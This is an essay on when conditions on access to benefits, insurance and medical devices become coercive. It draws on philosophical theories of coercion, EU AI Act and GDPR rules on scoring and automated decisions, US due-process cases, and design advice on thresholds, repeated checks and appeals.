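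A cluster of scores just above the threshold is weaker evidence. It shows that people are responding to the rule, but it can include both patients who sleep in the mask for an extra 20 minutes to reach four hours and patients who wear it while watching television. To tell them apart, a clinic could test a random sample of patients for sleepiness or blood pressure. It would have to keep the results from affecting coverage, because patients who could lose a machine because of their answers about sleepiness would soon learn which answers to give.

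## When is a condition on access coercive?

A patient who wears a CPAP mask in front of the television to log four hours gains only continued payment for the machine. Medicare could describe its rule as an offer to pay for machines that people use, while the patient could describe it as a threat to take the machine away. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about how to decide between such descriptions.

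### Offers and threats

A robber and a company selling a life-saving medicine could both say "your money or your life", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out. Philosophers tell them apart by comparing what happens to a person who refuses with a baseline, which is how that person would have fared without the proposal. The robber makes a threat because he would kill someone who refuses, and people who keep their money are not normally killed, whereas the company makes an offer because people who don't buy a medicine normally go without it.

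The philosopher Robert Nozick set out this approach in a 1969 essay. In his account, slightly simplified, one party coerces another if it credibly announces that an action will have a bad consequence, to prevent the action, and the other party refrains partly to avoid that consequence. A welfare agency does this when it announces that it will stop paying anyone who misses an appointment and a claimant attends partly to keep the money. If losing the payment leaves the claimant worse off than the baseline, the announcement is a threat.

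On Nozick's account, a claimant who misses the appointment and loses the money has not been coerced, because the threat did not change what they did. Kiener notes in *Coercion* that many theorists reject this and treat coercion as a technique that can fail. Either way, the number of penalties is a poor guide to how much an agency coerces people, since a threat that everyone obeyed would lead to no penalties.

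Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected" course of events. That can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, and the two differ in his best-known example. A slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens but a threat compared with what ought to happen, and most people see it as a threat.

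Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the proposal is a threat. But the recipient's preference doesn't always determine whether a condition is coercive. Most customers would prefer free electricity, yet a company that cuts off people who don't pay their bills is not usually coercing them.

### Worse off than a person ought to be

Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book is the standard statement of the moral view. He argued that a proposal is coercive if it threatens to leave someone worse off than they ought to be, usually by violating a right, and gives them no reasonable choice but to comply.

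*Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad* (Garnett, 2018) illustrates the moral view with two pharmacists. A private pharmacist charges a fair price of $50 for a medicine that a customer urgently needs. A public pharmacist, whose job is to dispense the same medicine free, demands a $50 bribe for it. Both customers must pay $50 or go without, but only the public pharmacist's customer seems to have been coerced, because that customer already had a right to the medicine.

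People often call a condition coercive in order to argue about what claimants are owed, but on Wertheimer's view they must settle that question first. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, asks who would still care about the label once that was settled. Two people who disagree about whether poor adults are owed health insurance will also disagree about whether Medicaid's work rule is coercive, and Wertheimer's account cannot help them resolve the disagreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer also accepted several possible baselines and chose between them depending on what was at issue, which leaves more room for dispute.

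Garnett raises a different problem with the case of a person in extreme poverty who sells a kidney for $1,000, far below its market price. The buyer did not cause the poverty and owes the seller nothing, so on the moral view the seller is not coerced, although many people think otherwise. Garnett concludes that "coercion" can mean either a wrong that one person does to another or the bad position of being subject to someone else's will. A condition on a benefit could put people in that position even if the agency had the right to impose it.

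### Can an offer coerce?

Zimmerman wanted an account of coercion that did not depend on rights. He kept the expected course of events as the baseline but argued that some offers are coercive too. In his example, a factory owner kidnaps a man, abandons him on an island and then offers him a terrible job there. The job is better than starving, so the proposal is an offer, but it is coercive because the owner is keeping the man from better jobs on the mainland. If a rival factory owner finds the man first and offers him an equally bad job, the rival exploits him but does not coerce him, because the rival did nothing to strand him.

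Zimmerman distinguishes between preventing someone from reaching a better alternative and merely not helping them to reach it. On this view, a car insurer does not coerce a young driver just because the local buses are poor. An insurer that hides a careful driver's score from competitors is a harder case, because keeping the score private could count as either preventing or not helping.

An editor gave Zimmerman two cases that suggest rights matter after all. In the first, a thief takes a car that a man needs for his living and offers to return it if the man does an unpleasant task. In the second, the man had stolen the car years earlier, and its real owner takes it back and makes the same offer. Apart from who has a right to the car, the cases are alike, but only the thief's offer is clearly coercive. Zimmerman said he was unsure whether the owner's was.

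Welfare agencies present the same difficulty. Suppose an agency stops a payment and offers to restore it if the claimant attends a course. It seems to matter whether the claimant was entitled to the payment or had obtained it by fraud, and Zimmerman's account leaves that out.

### How bad must the alternative be?

A threat must also be serious enough to matter. Zimmerman expresses this as a difference in utility, meaning how good each outcome is for the person:

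*u*(comply and avoid the consequence) − *u*(refuse and suffer it) ≥ *n*

Here *n* is the level at which pressure becomes coercive. A death threat clearly exceeds it, and a threat to tie someone's shoelaces together clearly does not. But Zimmerman could not decide whether a threat to throw ink on someone's $200 blazer unless they pay $199 exceeds it, and doubted that the level could be set precisely.

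The legal philosopher Joseph Raz approached the problem through autonomy, which he thought required an adequate range of options. Wall discusses Raz's example of a man who has fallen into a pit in *Autonomy and Options*. The man still has trivial choices, but he cannot lead his life on his own terms. Similarly, a job seeker who must either attend an appointment or miss the rent has a choice, but could not accept missing the rent.

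However, a lack of options can make a person unfree without anyone having coerced them, as with the man in the pit, whom nobody pushed. It is also hard to say what makes a range of options adequate. Wall points out that extra options can tempt people away from their own plans, and that a long list is useless to someone who sees no value in anything on it. Wall thinks adequacy demands more than philosophers usually suppose, and sees no plausible case for providing an adequate range to everyone.

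If Wall is right, people lack adequate options too often for that lack to show which conditions are coercive. Raz's idea is more useful for judging the loss of one particular service. A person can manage without a $20 discount but not without food, and we can recognize this without a complete theory of autonomy.

### What claimants may owe in return

Coercion can be justified. Few people object, for example, when governments threaten drunk drivers with penalties. Supporters of work conditions have argued that the conditions are good for claimants and fair to everyone else.

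The American political scientist Lawrence Mead made the first argument. Reason's *Working for a Living* (1992) summarises his view that requiring poor people to work raises their incomes and gives them discipline they badly need, and that they will be grateful for it. This is a paternalist argument, so it depends on claimants ending up better off. Research on sanctions gives mixed support at best for that claim, since some people found work faster but in worse-paid jobs.

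The political theorist Stuart White defends a version of the argument from fairness in *The Civic Minimum* (2003). As a review by the Citizen's Income Trust puts it, people who enjoy a high minimum share of what a society produces together owe that society a contribution in return. A person who takes the share but refuses to contribute is free-riding on those who work.

White argues that linking benefits to work can be just, depending on whether the society also prevents poverty, offers people the chance of meaningful work and reduces inherited advantages. According to a post on the University of Oxford's politics blog, tighter conditions in an unfair society may weaken the bargaining power of disadvantaged workers and add to the injustice they already suffer.

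Segall (2005) rejects White's conclusion, arguing that there is no civic duty to work and that what reciprocity requires depends on which theory of distributive justice one holds. Reciprocity also doesn't explain why governments attach work tests to benefits for the poor but not to other public money that better-off people receive. If the duty is to contribute, unpaid care for a relative should count as a contribution.

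Even supporters of reciprocity should distinguish the duty to contribute from the duty to prove that one has contributed. Reciprocity might justify asking a self-employed cleaner for reasonable evidence of her work, but she has contributed even if a state database has no record of it.

The argument also fits the CPAP rule poorly, because wearing a mask contributes nothing to other people. A better argument for Medicare's rule is that it reduces the waste of machines sitting unused.

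### The case from need, rights and inability

Critics of conditions argue that a benefit meant to meet a basic need should depend on the need alone, because people don't need less food after missing an appointment. The usual reply is that budgets are limited and other people have needs too. That reply is strongest where a service goes unused, as with an idle CPAP machine, and weakest where the claimant will certainly use it, as with money for rent.

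Olivier De Schutter, the UN's Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty, argues in *Far-right populism and the future of social protection* (2025) that work requirements turn social protection from a right into a favour that the state grants on its own terms. He accepts that they seem to move people into work faster, but objects that they push people into poor-quality jobs and that officials tend to sanction those who most need support. In the UK, those sanctioned included people with few qualifications or no car.

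De Schutter also argues that digital systems make it easier for governments to add conditions, because governments can use them to monitor claimants more closely and impose sanctions automatically. This is plausible, but most of his examples concern fraud detection or the recovery of overpayments, such as the French family benefits agency's use of algorithms to choose whom to investigate. They show that automating this work can go badly wrong, but they are not direct evidence that easier monitoring leads to more conditions.

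Rights can limit penalties without ruling out conditions altogether. Human Rights Watch's *Submission to the UN Special Rapporteur on Extreme Poverty and Human Rights* (2025) recommends that governments move away from sanctions, and that any they keep should never leave a person with less than they need for an adequate standard of living. In Australia, the main benefit was already below researchers' poverty line. If that line marks an adequate standard, any cut would break the rule for someone with no other income.

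The argument from inability holds even if one accepts a duty to work. A threat can motivate somebody who could attend an interview but would rather not, but not somebody who is in hospital that day. Human Rights Watch cites figures showing that the vast majority of UK sanctions in the first half of 2024 were for missing a work-focused interview. Unless officials find out why each person was absent, they cannot tell unwillingness from illness, confusion or a cancelled bus.

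### Five questions to ask about a condition

People who hold different moral theories can still agree on what to look for in a condition on access. *Advancing value pluralist approaches to social policy controversies* examines welfare conditions from six moral perspectives, including rights, paternalism and social justice, partly because people are drawn to several of these values at once. The arguments over coercion and reciprocity suggest five practical questions.

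1. Is the person owed the service, or already relying on it? Wertheimer's baseline makes entitlement decisive. Reliance matters on the expected baseline, because someone who has signed a lease on the strength of a benefit has more to lose than someone who never received it.
2. Can they reasonably do without it? The answer depends on the person's money and alternatives as well as on the service.
3. Can they comply? If they can't, the condition adds a penalty to whatever was already stopping them.
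4. Does the condition serve the purpose of the service? Kiener describes a view on which a proposal can be illegitimate because it ties an otherwise acceptable act to an unrelated demand. A person may report a crime to the police, for example, but may not threaten to report it unless the offender joins a clinical trial.
5. Can they contest the record? The philosopher Philip Pettit and others hold that people are unfree whenever someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person rarely does. A claimant who cannot challenge a demerit depends on the goodwill of whoever recorded it.

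How much pressure a condition puts on a person depends on how much they rely on the service and what alternatives they have. That pressure is harder to justify if the person cannot comply, if the condition has little to do with the service, or if nobody can correct the record.

### Coercive proxy optimisation

Coercive proxy optimisation means threatening people with the loss of something they cannot reasonably do without, in order to raise a score that no longer tracks the target outcome.

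Heavy pressure and poor measurement are separate problems, and either can occur alone. A drink-driving law puts heavy pressure on drivers, but a breath test measures something close to the danger the law is meant to prevent. A café that gives free coffee for steps counted by a phone may reward people who shake their phones, but it puts little pressure on customers because they can buy coffee instead. A job seeker who sends out hopeless applications to keep the rent paid faces both problems.

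The combination is worse than either failure alone because it is harder to notice. Many people will leave a scheme that has become pointless if they can, and the institution will notice their departure. But people who cannot leave will keep raising the score, so the institution's figures may improve while the scheme does less and less good.

The definition does not require anyone to intend this. Zimmerman thought intention sometimes matters to coercion. In his view, a prosecutor who brings a serious charge on weak evidence to frighten the defendant into a plea bargain is acting coercively, but one who brings the same charge because the evidence supports it is not. Intention may also affect how much blame an agency deserves. But a claimant wastes the same amount of time on useless applications whether an official planned it or nobody checked.

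### Four conditions compared

The table applies the questions to four conditions. The last two rows cover the two parts of coercive proxy optimisation.

| | Voluntary driving discount | CPAP rule | Australian job-seeker penalties | Medicaid work reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owed the service or relying on it? | Not owed; some come to rely on the price | Relying on the machine by month three | Relying on the payment | Members rely on it; applicants do not yet |
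| Can they do without it? | Usually | Only if they can buy a machine | Rarely | Not if they are ill and poor |
| Can they comply? | Mostly; night workers only in part | Many can; short sleepers struggle | About half of those assessed could not | Many can, but some cannot easily prove it |
| Does the condition serve the purpose? | Yes | Partly | Disputed | Disputed |
| Can they contest the record? | Often not, if the scoring is secret | The data, but not the threshold | Cancellations, but not demerits, at a tribunal | Yes, if they have documents |
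| Pressure they cannot refuse? | For few drivers | For poorer patients | For most | For many |
| Has the score come apart from the goal? | No, claims fell | Not in general | Probably, for people with unsuitable plans | Depends on the goal |

The Australian penalties come closest to coercive proxy optimisation. Most people on the benefit cannot do without it, and demerits they received under plans they could not meet are weak evidence of whether they were willing to work. The case is incomplete without evidence on whether completing the tasks helps people find jobs.

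The CPAP rule puts similar pressure on patients who cannot afford a machine, but hours of use do correlate with the benefit, even if the threshold is too high for some. If many patients began running the machine while awake to log hours, the rule would fit the definition of a coercive condition much better.

Medicaid's work rule is hard to classify because people disagree about its goal. If the goal is employment, 80 hours of paid work is very close to it, and the problem is missing proof of that work. If the goal is the health of people on low incomes, the usual purpose of health insurance, hours of work are only distantly related to it.

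### Which verdicts depend on the theory?

The driving discount is the easiest to judge. Drivers neither expect a discount nor have a right to one, so it is an offer on either baseline, and most drivers who refuse it can pay the ordinary price. Theorists disagree only about drivers such as the 19-year-old who can't afford any other policy. Raz's concern with options suggests that this driver is not choosing freely. Zimmerman would find coercion only if the insurer were blocking better offers, and Wertheimer only if the driver were owed affordable insurance.

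Whether Medicare's condition on CPAP coverage is coercive depends on what insured patients are owed. Medicare announces at the start that it will keep paying only if the patient uses the machine enough, so the trial is an offer compared with having no machine. On Wertheimer's account, it is a threat if patients are owed any treatment that helps them, even if they use it only three hours a night. Even then, patients who can easily buy a machine are not coerced, because they have a reasonable alternative.

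Australian job seekers expect their payment every fortnight, and most have no acceptable substitute. The penalties are therefore coercive whether coercion means making people worse off than they expected to be or leaving them without adequate options. A supporter of reciprocity could reply that nobody is owed money after refusing to look for work. That reply does not apply to people who were unable to meet their plans, or to the 964 people whose payments the government cancelled unlawfully, without an official making the decision they were owed.

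The choice of theory matters most for Medicaid. On the expected baseline, the work rule is a threat to existing members, who would otherwise keep their coverage, but an offer to new applicants, who have none. The rule would therefore be classified differently for two cooks with the same job and the same illness if only one was already enrolled. Once the checks became routine, members would also come to expect them, and the same rule would become an offer to them too. The slave owner's case raises the same problem, which is a good reason not to rely on expectations alone.

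If coercion is judged by what people are owed, each side's answer depends on whether it thinks health insurance is a right. If it is judged by people's alternatives, a sick person who cannot afford private insurance is under the same pressure whether she is already a member or is applying. But a member who works 80 hours a month and loses coverage because a letter was lost has a complaint on any of these views, because she expected to stay insured, cannot afford a substitute and has done the work that the rule's supporters say she owes.

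## What does the law allow?

European and American law addresses whether an institution may score people's behaviour, whether software may make decisions about them without human involvement, what an agency must do before it stops a benefit, and how much pressure a condition may exert. These questions are narrower than whether a condition is coercive in the philosophers' sense, which judges rarely have to decide.

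### May an institution score people's behaviour?

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, has banned "social scoring" since February 2025. Article 5(1)(c) covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. Nobody may sell or use such a system if the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate to the behaviour, or in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from. The ban applies to companies as well as governments.

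The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* apply the test of context to insurance. A life insurer breaks the ban if it obtains a customer's unrelated spending records from a bank and uses AI to set the premium from them. A car insurer may charge more when a telematics device records speeding, if the increase is proportionate to the risk. The guidelines do not explain how to measure proportionality, but one way is to compare the increase in premiums with the increase in claims. In Jin and Vasserman's study, the worst-scoring fifth of drivers made 40% more claims than unmonitored customers, so doubling their premiums would be hard to justify.

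Under the guidelines, a welfare agency may estimate the risk of fraud from data relevant to the benefit, but not from a claimant's internet connection or the nationality of their spouse. The guidelines also describe a municipality that withdraws benefits from residents it scores as untrustworthy, partly because they returned library books late or did too little volunteering. That punishment is out of proportion to the behaviour. The ban still applies when an official makes the final decision, if the score plays a sufficiently important role in it.

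Payment for a CPAP machine depends on how many hours the patient uses it, and a job seeker's payment depends on whether they miss appointments with their employment provider. Neither condition uses data from an unrelated context, so anyone challenging a similar condition in Europe would have to argue that the penalty was disproportionate and show that an AI system had produced the score.

### Which software counts as AI?

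According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), software that only carries out rules written by people is not an AI system. An AI system must be able to infer how to produce its output, for example by learning from data. On that reading, the Act would cover a face-matching model like India's but not Medicare's four-hour test, even if a European insurer adopted the test.

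The boundary is less clear for large rule-based programs. The guidelines count some "expert systems" as AI because these systems use logical inference to apply human experts' knowledge to new cases. A benefits program with hundreds of connected rules, like Australia's, could fit either description. The guidelines also exclude some uses of established statistical methods such as logistic regression, a formula that turns several facts about a person into a probability. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* argues that the Act does cover logistic regression when an agency uses it to decide eligibility for benefits.

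An agency might therefore avoid the Act by replacing a learned model with a crude cut-off. That would help claimants somewhat, because a fixed rule is easier to check. But Australia's software unlawfully cancelled 985 payments using only fixed rules.

### The rules for high-risk systems

AI systems that fall outside the ban may still count as "high-risk". That category includes systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits and healthcare, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also includes systems that assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance. Developers and users of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, control the quality of data and provide for human oversight.

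These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. According to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025), one reason was that the standards bodies had missed their deadlines for the technical standards that developers would follow. Until December 2027, the ban on social scoring applies without the detailed duties meant to keep permitted systems accurate.

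The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) interpret the benefits category broadly. Under the draft, a model that only flags claims for possible fraud is high-risk even if an official then investigates, because a flag can delay or stop a payment. The draft leaves out car insurance, so a telematics score that passes the tests in Article 5 will not face the high-risk duties.

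Health insurance is harder to classify. A model that sets premiums is high-risk, but the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, exempts systems that check whether a claim is valid under the policy. A private insurer that used AI to decide whether a patient had met a usage condition could argue that it was only managing claims. A public authority that used AI for the same check would be deciding access to healthcare, which is a high-risk use.

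### May software decide alone?

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), also applies to automated decisions made by fixed rules. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing a benefit clearly qualifies, but paying 0.5% more for car insurance probably does not.

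Software may still decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. An institution that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, put their case and contest the result. If the decision uses health data, such as CPAP logs, the institution needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

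Under the GDPR, people must give consent freely, so consent is a weak legal basis for putting conditions on something they need. According to the regulation's preamble, consent given to a public authority is unlikely to be free. A welfare agency that wants to use software to stop payments will therefore normally need a statute that authorizes it.

Institutions have tried to avoid Article 22 by having one organization calculate a score and another make the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that banks used to decide on loans. A woman who was refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her, and it gave only a general explanation. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no way to get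 an explanation, because the agency would not have to give one and the bank would not know how the score was calculated.

The ruling also matters outside credit. If a European data broker sold driving scores and insurers almost always followed them, the broker could be making automated decisions about drivers it had never dealt with. Similarly, if officials nearly always approve what the software recommends, the ruling's reasoning weakens the defence that an official approved each penalty.

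An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. A patient could learn, for instance, that using the machine for four hours on two more nights would have let them keep it.

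The court also ruled that a company that considers its method a trade secret must disclose it to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

The table compares how the EU rules would probably treat four systems.

| System | Social scoring ban | High-risk duties from December 2027 | GDPR Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
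| Learned driving score sets a car premium | Allowed if relevant and proportionate | No | Only if the effect is significant |
| Learned model sets a health insurance premium | Allowed if relevant and proportionate | Yes | Yes, with extra limits on health data |
| Learned model flags benefit claims | Allowed if relevant and proportionate | Yes | If officials draw strongly on the flag |
| Fixed rule stops a benefit automatically | Does not apply | No | Yes |

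### What must an agency do before it stops a benefit?

New York City used to end welfare payments first and offer a full hearing afterwards. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that this violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, because an eligible person who lost the payment might have nothing to live on while they waited. Before ending payments, the city had to give reasons, let the person present evidence and question hostile witnesses, and have an impartial official decide. Australia's immediate suspensions in the Penalty Zone would be hard to reconcile with that ruling.

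The Supreme Court did not extend the full protection to every benefit. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which concerned disability payments, it told judges to weigh three things: how much the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much a better procedure would reduce it, and what that procedure would cost the government. In Australia, officials rejected many of the providers' reports after talking to the job seeker. Reversals like these are useful evidence on the second point.

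Hearings work less well against software that nobody can explain. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) describes MiDAS, which Michigan introduced in 2013 to detect unemployment fraud. Over two years, the state used it to accuse more than 40,000 people without any human involvement and to demand penalties of 400%. An audit found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. More than a thousand of the accused declared bankruptcy.

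Gilman argues that individual hearings cannot correct errors on this scale, and are close to useless while the method stays secret. The right to a hearing also binds only the government, although private vendors increasingly run the systems. Compensation can take years. Michigan's supreme court did not confirm until 2022 that MiDAS's victims could seek damages for the violation of their rights. Governments do need to detect fraud, however. Gilman cites an official estimate that thieves took $100 billion to $135 billion in unemployment benefits during the pandemic, much of it through organised identity theft.

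Idaho used a statistical formula to set care budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities, and at first refused to reveal it, calling it a trade secret. When the claimants' lawyers got it disclosed, they found that officials had discarded about two thirds of the historical records because of flaws and had built the formula on the rest. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge held that the budgets violated due process because the formula was unreliable and people had no meaningful way to challenge the result.

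Arkansas lost on different grounds. Nurses there had used their judgment to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received. In 2016 the state switched to software that applied fixed rules to a questionnaire, the same system in which an assessor recorded no foot problems for an amputee. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. The lawsuit revealed that programmers had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, an error that affected hundreds of people. But the state judge who struck down the system in 2018 did so because the agency had adopted it without properly notifying the public and inviting comments.

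A Dutch court went further and stopped a system called SyRI (System Risk Indication) without waiting for proof that it had harmed a particular claimant. SyRI linked records from many public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government used it in poorer neighbourhoods and did not tell residents that it had analysed their data. The government said the software did not learn from data, but the judges could not check this because the risk model was kept secret.

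In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but found that the law had too few safeguards and made the system too hard to verify. Ruling on the law itself avoids the main weakness of individual hearings, where a person has to wait for a false accusation and then disprove it without seeing the model.

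### How far may a condition press?

American governments can often withdraw a benefit altogether, but they cannot always make it conditional on a person giving up a constitutional right. Lawyers call this limit the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions. In *Sherbert v. Verner* (1963), South Carolina had refused unemployment benefit to a Seventh-day Adventist who would not work on Saturdays, her Sabbath. The Supreme Court ruled that the state could not make her choose between her religion and the benefit.

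Courts have ruled less consistently on conditions that involve monitoring. In *Wyman v. James* (1971), the Supreme Court let New York end payments to a mother who refused to let a caseworker visit her home. In 2014 a federal appeals court struck down a Florida law that required welfare applicants to pass a drug test even when the state had no reason to suspect them individually of using drugs. The court held that agreeing to a search to get a benefit does not make the search reasonable. Fewer than 3% of the applicants tested were positive. A state that required claimants to carry a phone that tracked them all day could face a similar challenge.

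The doctrine offers little help against an ordinary work rule, because the US Constitution does not guarantee benefits without work. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had unconstitutionally coerced states by threatening to remove all of their Medicaid funding if they refused to expand the programme, a threat Chief Justice John Roberts called "a gun to the head". That ruling rests on states' independence from the federal government, and judges have not extended its protection to individuals, even though a person who needs Medicaid to pay for cancer treatment depends on the money at least as much as a state does.

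American law limits the financial pressure that workplace health plans can put on employees. Plans generally may not charge people more because of their health, but wellness programmes are a partial exception. If a reward depends on meeting a health target or completing an activity such as a walking programme, it may not exceed 30% of the cost of covering one employee, or 50% for anti-smoking programmes. When coverage costs $9,000 a year, the 30% limit is $2,700. The limit is the same whether the employer calls the difference a discount or a surcharge.

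The plan must also offer another way to earn the reward. If the reward depends on meeting a health target, such as a body mass index, the plan must offer the alternative to anyone who misses the target. If the reward depends on an activity, the plan must offer the alternative to people whose medical condition makes the activity unreasonably difficult or unsafe. This requirement answers the objection that some people are unable to comply more directly than most welfare conditions do. The rules don't limit rewards for merely taking part, such as completing a questionnaire regardless of the answers.

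Under a separate law on disability discrimination, employees' answers to medical questions in these programmes must be voluntary. In 2016 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces that law, issued a rule that an incentive of up to 30% left the choice voluntary. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, sued. A federal judge found in 2017 that the commission had not adequately explained its choice of 30%, and cancelled that part of the rule with effect from 2019. In January 2021 the commission proposed allowing only token incentives, such as a water bottle, but withdrew the proposal a month later. Like Zimmerman, it had difficulty deciding how much pressure is too much.

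### Where lawful and defensible come apart

A condition can satisfy all of these rules and still be hard to defend. Judges stopped Arkansas's Medicaid work rule in 2019 because federal officials had approved it without properly considering the loss of coverage. Congress has since written a national work rule into statute, which removes that objection, but a self-employed cleaner will find it just as hard to prove her hours. A hearing also can't help a CPAP patient who benefits from three hours of use a night but fails the compliance test, if the test measured that use accurately. The law requires only that wellness programmes be reasonably designed to promote health, so employers can probably keep running them even though the randomised trials found no significant improvement in health.

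The law can also obstruct a system that would treat people better. The European Commission's examples of banned social scoring include a labour agency that uses data on chronic illness and addiction to decide which unemployed people get support. But the same data could show who cannot meet a standard job-search plan, which Australian officials often learned only after people had collected demerits. An agency that used health records only to reduce people's requirements would have a good defence, because the ban concerns unfavourable treatment. However, the Commission warns that favouring some people can count as treating others unfavourably, so a cautious lawyer might advise the agency not to look at health records.

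The high-risk rules create a similar problem for automatic data checks. Suppose an agency used a learned model only to confirm that people had complied, and sent every doubtful case to an official. Claimants would have less to prove, and the model could not cut anyone off. The European Commission's draft would still treat the system as high-risk if the system granted benefits, unless an exemption applied, such as the one for narrow procedural tasks. The draft's reason is that a mistaken grant can later lead the agency to demand the money back. Robodebt is evidence of how much harm such demands can do.

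## What would a defensible system need?

Designers can protect people more than the law requires. They make their choices in a rough order, and later choices can't fix a mistake in an earlier one. For example, a fair appeal helps little if the threshold has nothing to do with the outcome. Most of the choices are the same for fixed rules and learned models.

### Should there be a condition at all?

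An institution with a record of people's behaviour can use it to offer reminders and support rather than to decide who loses a service. Mistakes then do little harm, and people who would have failed a condition still get help.

Support also has limits. Coached CPAP patients, for instance, used their machines more, but lost most of that gain once the coaching stopped. The case for making access conditional on compliance is strongest when an institution has already tried support, unused services go to waste, and people can comply and have alternatives if they don't.

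### Does the metric predict the outcome?

Before an institution restricts access to a service based on a score, it should show that people who score higher do better on the target outcome, and that raising someone's score improves that outcome. Existing records may be enough to show the first, but showing the second usually takes an experiment. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) argues for judging predictive systems as interventions, not only by how accurately they predict.

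A learned score also needs testing where the institution will use it. Wang and colleagues describe a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which the health software company Epic released in 2017. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition above one who doesn't, so a coin toss would score 0.5. Hundreds of hospitals used the model before outside researchers measured its AUC at 0.63 in 2021.

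### Setting the threshold from the costs of both errors

Suppose *q* is the probability that a person below the threshold would get nothing from the service, *B* is what the institution gains by withdrawing it from such a person, and *H* is the harm of withdrawing it from someone who would have benefited. Withdrawal does more good than harm only if

*qB* > (1 − *q*)*H*

If the harm is nine times the gain, the institution needs to be more than 90% sure.

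Kaiser's data allow a rough test of Medicare's CPAP rule. Of the patients who would have failed it, 64% were not using their machines a year later and about 21% were averaging at least two hours a night. Leaving aside the 15% in between, withdrawing the machines is worthwhile only if the harm to a patient who loses a useful machine (*H*) is less than about three times the benefit of recovering an idle one (*B*). If recovering an idle machine saves $500, *H* must be less than about $1,500. The true limit is probably somewhat higher, because the study left out patients who never used their machines.

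People will disagree about the value of *H*, and Wang and colleagues note that most predictive systems have no agreed way of weighing the two errors. If an institution publishes its figures, others can at least challenge them.

### Missing records and exemptions

Treating missing data as compliance makes the institution responsible for a broken sensor, which it chose and can replace. A time limit would mostly solve the problem of people unplugging their modems to exploit this rule. The institution could assume compliance for two months while staff contact the person, repair the device or take a reading over the phone. Anyone who unplugged a modem on purpose would gain at most two months of service.

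An institution should also look for people who are exempt before it tests compliance, since they are often too ill or confused to apply. It can search its own files first, then ask everyone a few plain questions and accept the answers provisionally.

Those files will contain mistakes. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) point out in *Rethinking the Loop* that when software matches records across databases, benefit recipients can spot errors that staff cannot, because they know which records are not theirs. An agency could therefore show people the records it has found before it relies on those records.

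### The arithmetic of repeated checks

A monthly check that wrongly fails 1% of compliant people sounds accurate. But if errors are independent from month to month, the chance of at least one wrong failure in a year is

1 − 0.99¹² = 11.4%

Requiring two failures before any loss reduces this to

1 − 0.99¹² − (12 × 0.01 × 0.99¹¹) = 0.6%

Real systems gain less because errors tend to fall on the same people. A self-employed cleaner whose income never appears in a payroll database fails every month. The table shows three groups of compliant people, all with a monthly error rate of about 1%.

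| Who fails | At least one wrong failure in a year | At least two |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, at random | 11.4% | 0.6% |
| Half the failures random, half the same people every month | 6.3% | 0.7% |
| The same people every month | 1.0% | 1.0% |

In the middle row, five people in every 1,000 always fail. A two-failure rule protects nearly everyone else, but it only delays those five people's loss of the service by a month. They make up about three quarters of the people who wrongly lose it under this rule.

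A second check helps people whose records never match only if it uses a different source. If a phone call can confirm compliance for nine in ten of them, wrongful losses in the bottom row fall from 1.0% to 0.1%. The institution pays for the calls, and some people who did not comply keep the service a little longer.

### Notice, and service during an appeal

A useful notice tells people which record and rule the institution used, what would have changed the result, and how to contest it. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban report that notices about automated benefit decisions are often vague or contradictory, so people do not know what they have to prove.

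*Beyond Explanation* (2026) compares legal challenges by how much evidence about the system the challengers obtained. Challengers in Michigan, Idaho and Arkansas had full access and succeeded, while those challenging Indiana's automated welfare system had none and failed. Access does not always determine the outcome, since California reversed mass lockouts of unemployment claimants without it.

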